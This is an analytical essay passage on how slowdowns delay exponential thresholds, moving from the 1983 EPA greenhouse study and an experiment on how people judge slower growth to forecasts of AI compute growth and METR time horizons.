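The Christian Science Monitor's *'Greenhouse effect' poses serious problem, EPA says* (1983) gives 2040 as the date for 2°C without any new policy. That was 57 years away, so the 15 years gained from the coal ban would have lengthened the wait by about a quarter. Cutting the growth rate of an ordinary exponential by a fifth has the same effect. The 15-year estimate may have been too high, because the EPA ignored the carbon dioxide from burning wood and other plant matter in place of coal, assuming that people would plant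 enough trees to absorb it.

The delays are short partly because carbon dioxide accumulates. Nearly half of what people emit stays in the air, according to Einhorn and Charo, so the concentration continues to rise even when emissions fall. In a simplified example, emissions grow 2% a year and the threshold is a running total of 60 times this year's emissions, which the world reaches in 39 years. Cutting emissions by a third today, then letting them grow at the old rate, delays that by 12 years. Halving their growth rate instead delays it by less than eight.

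The timing of this level cut also matters, unlike with an ordinary exponential. If emissions fall by a third only after 20 years, the delay shrinks from 12 years to about seven, because everything people emit before the cut still counts.

EPA researchers John Hoffman and Stephen Seidel gave further reasons in a chapter of Abrahamson and Ciborowski's *The Greenhouse Effect* (1988). The oceans absorb heat and delay the warming of the air, so some warming from past emissions was still to come and no policy could prevent it. Other greenhouse gases were also accumulating. Even if the world had frozen its emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, their concentration would have risen several-fold.

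The measures also reduced emissions slowly. In the past, one main source of energy had taken about 50 years to replace another, partly because power plants and other equipment last for decades. Hoffman and Seidel estimated that even a worldwide 300% tax on fossil fuels would cut emissions by only about a third by 2025.

Substitution weakened the measures further. If taxes reduced fossil fuel use in the United States by 15%, fuel would become cheaper elsewhere and other countries would burn more, so world emissions would fall by only 3%. A ban on shale oil achieved almost nothing because companies could make synthetic oil from coal instead. A ban on coal would have worked for some decades, until shale oil replaced it. Banning both worked for longer because neither could replace the other, but Einhorn and Charo thought that eliminating coal was close to politically impossible. The United States,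 the Soviet Union and China held 82% of the world's coal and would have lost $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion in revenue.

The projections were very uncertain. The EPA calculated that gases such as methane and nitrous oxide could bring 2°C of warming forward by 15 years or delay it by as much as 30. That range is wider than the difference in timing between doing nothing and banning both coal and shale oil.

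Many people took the study to mean that policy could not delay the warming much. *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, a conference comment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, disputed that reading and stressed how little scientists understood about the role of the other gases. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that, according to the EPA, no policy could delay the warming, although the study had projected that a coal ban would delay it by 15 years.

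The newspaper was covering a new model from the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank. In the model, waiting 30 years before acting would add between 0.45 and 1.44 degrees Fahrenheit (0.25 to 0.8°C) to the eventual warming. This does not necessarily conflict with the EPA's short delays, because the EPA estimated when warming would reach 2°C, while the institute estimated how much warming would eventually occur. A policy that hardly changes the date of the first 2°C can still prevent a lot of warming later. Hoffman and Seidel also said that preventive policies could not stop significant warming in the next forty years but could reduce its size in the twenty-first century.

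Seidel, the study's main author, later told Gizmodo that alternatives to fossil fuels had become far cheaper than expected and that he could not find the word "wind" anywhere in the report. The study considered how companies could get around a ban by switching to other fossil fuels, but it underestimated how much easier clean substitutes could make a transition. It estimated the delays that the policies would have achieved with the technology people foresaw in 1983.

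### How people judge a slowdown

Even well-educated people underestimate what slower growth achieves, but the size of the error depends heavily on the question. Schonger and Sele randomly gave each student one of four versions of a question about an epidemic. Each version asked for either a number of cases or a length of time, and described growth by either doubling times or daily rates (26% without measures to slow the spread and 9% with them).

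The students also estimated the course of the epidemic with and without the measures. The shares who underestimated the benefit of the measures, and the speed of the epidemic without them, were:

| Question asks for | Growth described by | Underestimated the benefit | Underestimated growth without measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Daily growth rate | 94% | 90% |
| Cases | Doubling time | 87% | 67% |
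| Time | Daily growth rate | 44% | 42% |
| Time | Doubling time | 36% | 21% |

The share of students who underestimated the benefit was about 50 percentage points lower when students were asked about time instead of cases. Giving doubling times instead of growth rates lowered the share by only seven or eight points, which could be chance. Doubling times did clearly help students estimate the growth itself. Without the measures, the country would have about a million cases after 30 days, but the median estimate was 15,000 among students who saw growth rates and 256,000 among those who saw doubling times.

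Knowing about the problem did not keep participants from underestimating growth. When the experiment took place, Switzerland had closed its universities and most of its shops because of COVID-19. More than four fifths of the students who estimated cases thought that other participants would guess too low, yet most of them did so themselves. Bartlett, a physicist, was also surprised when he first used his formula to work out how long American coal would last at a particular rate of growth. The answer, 44 years, seemed so short that he repeated the calculation, blamed his new calculator and finally checked the result with pencil and paper.

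People also seem to misjudge a slowdown more than they misjudge growth. The number of cases avoided is the number without the measures minus the number with them, so students could have subtracted one of their own estimates from the other. Among those who answered the question about the measures first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a number smaller than this difference. Schonger and Sele (2021), who analyzed the same data further in *Intuition and exponential growth*, argue that this matters because real decisions are usually between faster and slower growth, not between growth and none.

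Time is easier to estimate, probably because it needs less arithmetic. The time gained is ten doublings at five extra days each, while to find the number of cases avoided, a student has to double 974 ten times. The experiment used only one scenario, and its round numbers may have made the time question unusually easy. The table also counts only answers that were too low, while the median student who saw growth rates and estimated time guessed ten days too high.

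## Why growth in AI computing power may slow

Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed sharply once, though nobody decided to slow it. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You added up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the exponential growth rate, g, fell by about half.

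The 2023 figure reflects an unusual year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for computing power and Nvidia's H100 chip was new. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 a year later, by Epoch AI's count. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find that change statistically significant. It could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, are evidence against a slowdown. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which produces them, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026.

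### Sales, stock and the capacity to run agents

The nine-month doubling time applies to sales of new chips, but AI companies use the whole stock of chips sold so far. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while because earlier sales were so small. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By its estimates, the stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too.

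These estimates count all chips sold, including those still in a warehouse waiting for a data center. Epoch AI derives the estimates from Nvidia's revenue and chip prices, then spreads the result over calendar quarters.

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The compute figure counts only how many operations the chips can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. The capacity figure uses an index that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. An agent needs both because the chips must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory as it writes, and they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Measured by this index, capacity doubles in about five and a half months, compared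 with nearly nine for compute. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

The leading companies have also grown faster than the industry, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If a company had a tenth of the world's chips and increased its holdings fourfold a year, while the world total grew 2.6-fold, it would have all of them in a little over five years. Its growth would have to slow towards the industry's rate long before then.

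### Longer lead times

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI published the most specific argument for a slowdown. It concerns lead time, the time between planning an AI project and deploying the resulting model.

Growth in AI computing power may slow partly because investors don't know how much a larger investment in compute will earn. The second phase of Colossus, a data center built by Elon Musk's xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Scaling that up a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion, and nearly all of it would be wasted if the returns disappointed. Investors are therefore likely to scale up in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns from each step before paying for the next.

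Larger steps also take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but beyond a certain size it has to build things:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
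| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion, an increase of four orders of magnitude, adds four to five years to the lead time, or roughly a year per order of magnitude. Investors then wait longer after each successive increase to learn whether it paid off, so the next one starts later.

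Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach that level around 2035.

A delay of five years may seem too long, since $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 orders of magnitude and should add less than two years to the lead time. But the company has to wait at every step along the way, and the waits add up. A simple version of the calculation comes close to their date. Suppose each 2.2-fold expansion takes a year at first. It is about a third of an order of magnitude, so it makes the next expansion four months longer. The expansions then take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months:

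| Value of compute | Years from mid-2025 at steady growth | Years with lengthening lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $73 billion | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| $160 billion | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| $351 billion | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| $773 billion | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 9.3 |

The growth rate falls a little with each step, so the slowdown resembles the declining growth rates discussed earlier more than a single rate cut. The delay is small at first and then grows quickly.

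The delay also depends heavily on the extra lead time per tenfold increase, which is the least certain number in the argument. Edelman and Ho say it could plausibly be only four months, which in the simple version would shrink the delay from four years to 16 months. They also mention ways to reduce the delay. A company can apply for permits before it has the money, a government could pay for a crash program, and investors might learn to predict returns from better benchmarks instead of waiting for a finished product. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

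### What companies had built by 2026

Companies have built very large data centers faster than the argument assumed. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2 start with no working chips in February 2025 and show the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, about 16 months later. Edelman and Ho allowed two to three years for a site of that kind. They also expected Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's list now shows it overtaking every other site by January 2028.

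The same list contains some evidence of a slowdown ahead. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. After Colossus 2, however, no planned site sets a new record until October 2027, and from July 2026 to January 2028 the record doubles only about every ten months. The list may show a slowdown because it is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so some record holders of early 2028 may not have been visible in mid-2026.

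Investors have also been less cautious than assumed in the argument. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. If OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year instead of 2.2-fold, the simple calculation gives a trillion dollars' worth of compute in early 2032, even with an extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase.

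None of this refutes the slowdown itself. The table's two columns are identical after one year and differ by only four months at the next step, so OpenAI's growth up to the end of 2026 could hardly show which is right. The evidence does suggest that a year per tenfold increase was too pessimistic for data centers, but it doesn't yet test the estimate for chip factories, which have the longest lead times.

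Growth in the compute used for training runs may have slowed sooner. Edelman and Ho thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, the trend since 2020, until 2026 or 2027 by giving training a larger share of their chips. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2025 was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in December 2026 was 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra. That is less than double in 14 months, whereas the trend would have produced a sixfold increase. But about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest, so a larger run could easily be missing.

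### Money

Sources disagree about whether money will run short soon. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck and cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centers and chips, much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026.

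That debt was affordable partly because other companies backed it. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest group of backed loans carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for those without backing. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first. Smaller cloud companies without a partner like Broadcom may well find capital as scarce as The Information describes.

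AI shares then fell in the autumn. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, lost about $1.8 trillion in value after the November votes on data centers, according to a headline in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later Anthropic still raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. The strongest companies could therefore still raise money from investors despite the fall.

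Exponentially growing spending would use up even that sum quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. At that rate $81 billion would last two years, but if spending continues to quadruple every year, Bartlett's formula for how long an oil reserve lasts gives less than one year. Anthropic also has revenue, so it doesn't have to pay for everything with money from the shares. The large cloud companies face a similar constraint. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that they would have to draw on savings or outside investors.

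A financing shock would also take time to affect the amount of compute. Anthropic's lenders committed their money in advance and release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the chips arrive. If investors became reluctant today, the first projects affected would be those that companies have not yet financed, most of which would have opened in 2028 or later.

### Power and permits

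The record for power capacity at a single data center doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. The difference comes from newer chips, which do more calculations per watt. These doubling times imply an efficiency gain of roughly 40% a year. If companies could get no more electricity, they could still increase compute at about that rate by replacing old chips with new ones. That would be a rate cut of 70% from the present growth of the largest sites. So far power has not held companies back that much, although Edelman and Ho note that large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

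Local opposition, a newer obstacle, could lead whole states to restrict construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that 13 states account for 70% of the data center capacity planned in the United States for 2028 (cited in Linford, 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*). Ten of those states elected governors in November 2026, and nine candidates wanted to pause new construction. State restrictions would matter worldwide because 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

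Even so, blocking sites delays growth only briefly unless the restrictions keep tightening. Permanently keeping a fifth of new chips out of use would be a level cut with k equal to 1.25. With a doubling time of nine months, new capacity would then reach any given level about three months later. Blocking half would delay it by nine months, or less if companies found sites elsewhere. Permits also make individual projects less predictable. Linford (2026) reports in *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI* that Belgium halted a nearly finished Google data center in November 2026 after its amended permit was revoked.

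### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

For years, people have expected growth in compute to run out. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling about every three months, which is about a 16-fold increase each year. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019), Garfinkel argued that such fast growth was less sustainable than people had assumed, which was a reason to expect a slowdown "pretty soon".

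In 2022 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, went further in a report also called *AI and Compute*. It wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun" because training was expensive, chips were in short supply, and very large numbers of processors were hard to coordinate. CSET thought companies almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

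Both forecasts were right that 16-fold growth could not last, but it had already ended by the time they were made. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, which works out at about 5.3-fold growth a year. Since 2020, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the average rate has hardly changed. At that rate, training compute grew more than a hundredfold in the three years after CSET's forecast.

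The three obstacles were real, but companies could overcome each with enough money, and after ChatGPT they had a reason to spend it. Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. CSET showed convincingly that growth was becoming harder to sustain, but not how much investors would pay to sustain it. Edelman and Ho's argument is stronger because money alone cannot make a chip factory much faster to build. But it also depends on how long investors are willing to wait between steps, which in 2026 was not long.

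The later a slowdown in growth starts, the less it delays reaching the threshold. If the threshold is five doublings away and each doubling takes nine months, halving the growth rate today would delay reaching it by 45 months, while halving the rate three years from now would delay it by nine months.

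## How slower compute growth would delay AI that can do longer tasks

According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), time horizons should grow half as fast if research compute does. The paper projects that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's compute follows the company's own 2025 spending forecast. This projection starts from METR's long-run trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, but the latest figures show them doubling about twice as fast.

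### How the choice of trend moves the date

The estimated doubling time depends on which models are counted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run figure of 196 days, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure is the least certain because it comes from the fewest models.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about five doublings longer. Starting from Opus 4.5, the three doubling times give these forecasts:

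| Models counted | Doubling time | Time horizon in November 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The first and last dates are almost 18 months apart. That is about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain by pacing.

The long-run rate turned out to be too slow for 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from that January. The long-run rate implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median guess was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that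 long. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

In November, METR published results from a new set of longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons double every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is close to the 37 hours in the middle row of the table, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

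A time horizon of 40 hours is only 2.1 doublings short of a month. Counting from November 2026, AI reaches a one-month horizon in July 2027 if time horizons double every 3.6 months, and in February 2028 if they double every seven. The choice of trend now moves the date by seven months instead of 18, because fewer doublings remain.

Errors in the time horizons matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less reliable, and a systematic error in the human times could make them all 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date when AI can do month-long tasks by about four months. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its method that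 had made the time horizons of recent models up to a quarter too long, a difference that would shift the date by about a month.

The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR-style time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI would manage month-long tasks in that kind of work five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, after it managed them on METR's tests. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the wait longer.

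### Why time horizons should grow in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C).

C is the training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is some smooth function that nobody needs to know in advance. They also assume that companies find better algorithms by running experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

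The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, E is the compute used for experiments, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The economist Charles Jones developed this equation in the 1990s to explain how research drives economic growth. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

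growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

As algorithms improve, the same amount of experiment compute raises their efficiency by a smaller percentage. For example, if λ and β are both 1, a company whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice the experiment compute to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

Now suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Since the growth rates of A and C add,

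growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

The growth of A depends on the growth of E. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, the fraction E^λ / A^β shrinks and algorithmic progress slows down. If A^β grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate of A is steady only when both grow equally fast, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then C and E both grow as fast as the total. Putting this into the earlier equation gives

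growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Time horizons therefore grow in proportion to research compute, as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. If γ had changed, at least one of those rates would have changed.

They estimate that γ is about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. Time horizons should then grow 0.89 times as fast as research compute. This fits OpenAI's record, since the two trends are nearly parallel on a logarithmic graph. Doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute but only 2.2 times as much research compute, because larger experiments also improve the algorithms.

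When compute grows more slowly, the length of the tasks AI can do also grows more slowly. The full effect takes some months to appear, because algorithms at first keep improving at nearly their old rate.

A company could offset some of the slowdown by changing how it divides its compute between training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues argue that this would matter little if each use's share matched its returns, which for OpenAI would mean about half each. But elsewhere in the paper they assume that training gets only a tenth. Doubling that share would take a ninth of the experiments' compute and, by their equations, lengthen the time horizon by about 30%. This one-time gain equals less than three months of growth at the long-run rate.

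### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The theory predicts that plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, will give a straight line with slope γ for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

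A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with a shared-slope R² of 0.906. This means that once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, the common slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. An R² of 1 would mean that the points for every combination lay exactly on a straight line with the same slope.

The points leveled off somewhat at the top. This could be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. That uses extra compute inefficiently, and the leading companies have probably kept data and model size in better balance. Replacing each model's compute with the amount that a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss corrects for this, and raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949.

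The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two model families, and some leveling off remained after the correction. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It also covers only half of the theory, because models in the same family share the same algorithms, so comparing them cannot show whether algorithms improve because of experiment compute.

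The historical record cannot show this either. OpenAI's compute grew steadily throughout the period, and its staff grew about 1.6-fold a year. Better algorithms could have come from the experiments that more compute allowed, from more researchers, or from both. Separating these effects would require a period when compute growth slowed but growth in the number of researchers did not.

As a further check, the researchers calculated how fast algorithms must have improved to account for METR's trend. They got about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate made from different data. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 2-fold to 37-fold, so almost any estimate would have fallen within it.

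### Projected delays under OpenAI's spending forecast

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate in the forecast's last year. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

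In the slowdown scenario, AI that can do week-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives two years late, and AI that can do month-long tasks arrives four years late, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. The researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative and have published a web tool that converts any other compute trajectory into a forecast of time horizons.

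Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the doublings they require happen after compute slows. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working month requires 2.1 doublings, which take 14 months at the long-run rate. In the projection, the slowdown adds two years to this, for a total of 38 months. Time horizons are then growing about three eighths as fast as before, so each further doubling adds almost a year to the delay.

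Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. METR finds similar trends for 50% and 80% time horizons, but the 80% time horizon is always shorter, so it reaches any given length later. If it is a fifth as long, for example, it lags by 2.3 doublings. When the trend slows to three eighths of its old speed, those doublings add a little over two years to the delay, which is most of the difference between a four-year delay and a seven-year one.

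The delays grow much longer if additional compute brings diminishing returns. The leveling off among the Llama and Qwen models may mean that γ falls as compute rises. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute if γ is 0.45 and ten times as much if γ falls to 0.3. Reaching week-long tasks then takes more doublings of compute, and more of those doublings happen after the slowdown has begun.

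The evidence for those five extra years is weak. Letting γ fall improved the fit only slightly, from 0.949 to 0.972, and diminishing returns would slow the growth of time horizons even if compute kept growing at its old rate. The researchers treat their main projection as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

Another reason to suspect diminishing returns is that the years Whitfill and colleagues studied include the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The time horizons of OpenAI's models rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about two hours for o3 in 2025. The same increase in compute might therefore achieve less on longer tasks. So far, though, growth in time horizons has not slowed since they passed 30 minutes.

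### Does AI research need more compute to speed up?

The equation for algorithmic progress leaves out the people who do the research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.

L is the amount of research labor, and α is labor's share of the total weight, with experiment compute making up the rest. The estimate of α for OpenAI is 0.67, which gives labor twice the weight of compute. If compute growth halves and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%. For a threshold 20 months away, the delay is then about 16 months instead of 20.

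The difference is small, even though labor has so much weight, because training compute still affects time horizons directly and staff numbers grow so slowly that they contributed little to past progress. The difference would be even smaller if a company hired less when its compute growth slowed, which is plausible because staff and compute both cost money.

AI agents could change this by increasing research labor much faster than any company could by hiring. If total human and AI labor grew tenfold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by only about 30%. But agents also run on chips, so slower compute growth would eventually limit their number.

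It is still hard to tell how much research labor AI adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. Those using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, and research also involves choosing what to work on. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

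The main model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If experiment compute stops growing, A^β rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. With β equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. More AI researchers would not help, because the equation has no term for them.

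Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only while compute is the bottleneck, or until a software-only singularity begins. Anyone who thinks such a singularity is likely should expect a compute slowdown to cause a shorter delay than forecast.

### How progress in 2026 affects the projection

A doubling time of 3.6 months means time horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the long-run rate. If time horizons always grew in proportion to research compute, compute would now have to grow at least tenfold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has grown only fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. To make up the difference, a dollar would have to buy at least two and a half times as much compute each year as the year before, far beyond the usual rate of improvement.

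So something other than the growth of total compute has probably sped up the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, points to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Companies used little compute for it at first, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the total. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

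This would also explain why Epoch AI found the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics. But reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause, since pretraining also sped up in 2026. Another cause may be that AI is contributing to AI research. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

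If reinforcement learning was the main cause, time horizons could go back to growing in proportion to compute after the one-time boost ends. Whitfill and colleagues' result would then still hold, but from a higher starting point. If AI's own research was the main cause, compute matters less than they assumed, and slowing its growth would have less effect.

Even if proportionality holds, the projected four-year delay for month-long tasks has probably disappeared. In the projection, compute growth slows only around 2028. At the current pace, AI will be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability by July 2027, before the slowdown starts. It will be able to do them with 80% reliability around March 2028 if the 80% time horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% time horizon.

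The slowdown would have more effect on tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. At the current pace, AI would do these with 50% reliability around the end of July 2028. If time horizons grew at only three eighths of that pace from January 2028, as they do late in the projection, AI would reach that reliability about a year later.

The delay would be longer for real work if Naam is right about how far AI's performance on it lags behind its performance on METR's tests. If that gap stays at 33-fold, AI would do month-long tasks at OpenAI with 80% reliability in the autumn of 2029 at the current pace. The same slowdown would delay that by almost three years, to the summer of 2032.

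## Slowing compute while algorithms keep improving

The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues projected depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute growth. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, slowing compute growth buys much less time, because it lowers only one of the two rates that add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes figures from Epoch AI in which training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. In orders of magnitude, compute adds 0.56 a year and algorithms add 0.48. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore slows the total by only 27%, which moves a threshold 20 months away to 27 months, instead of the 40 months that would result from halving both rates. Stopping compute growth entirely moves the threshold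 to 43 months, the longest delay that limiting compute growth can produce unless it also slows algorithmic progress.

The essay describes a forecast that was wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much effective compute an AI as capable as a human would need, and when companies would have it. Her forecast centered on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median date to 2043. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but compute alone grew that fast, before counting better algorithms. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

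Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a leading 2012 model halved about every 16 months. She warned at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, such as image recognition, than on hard ones.

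### A speed limit for training compute

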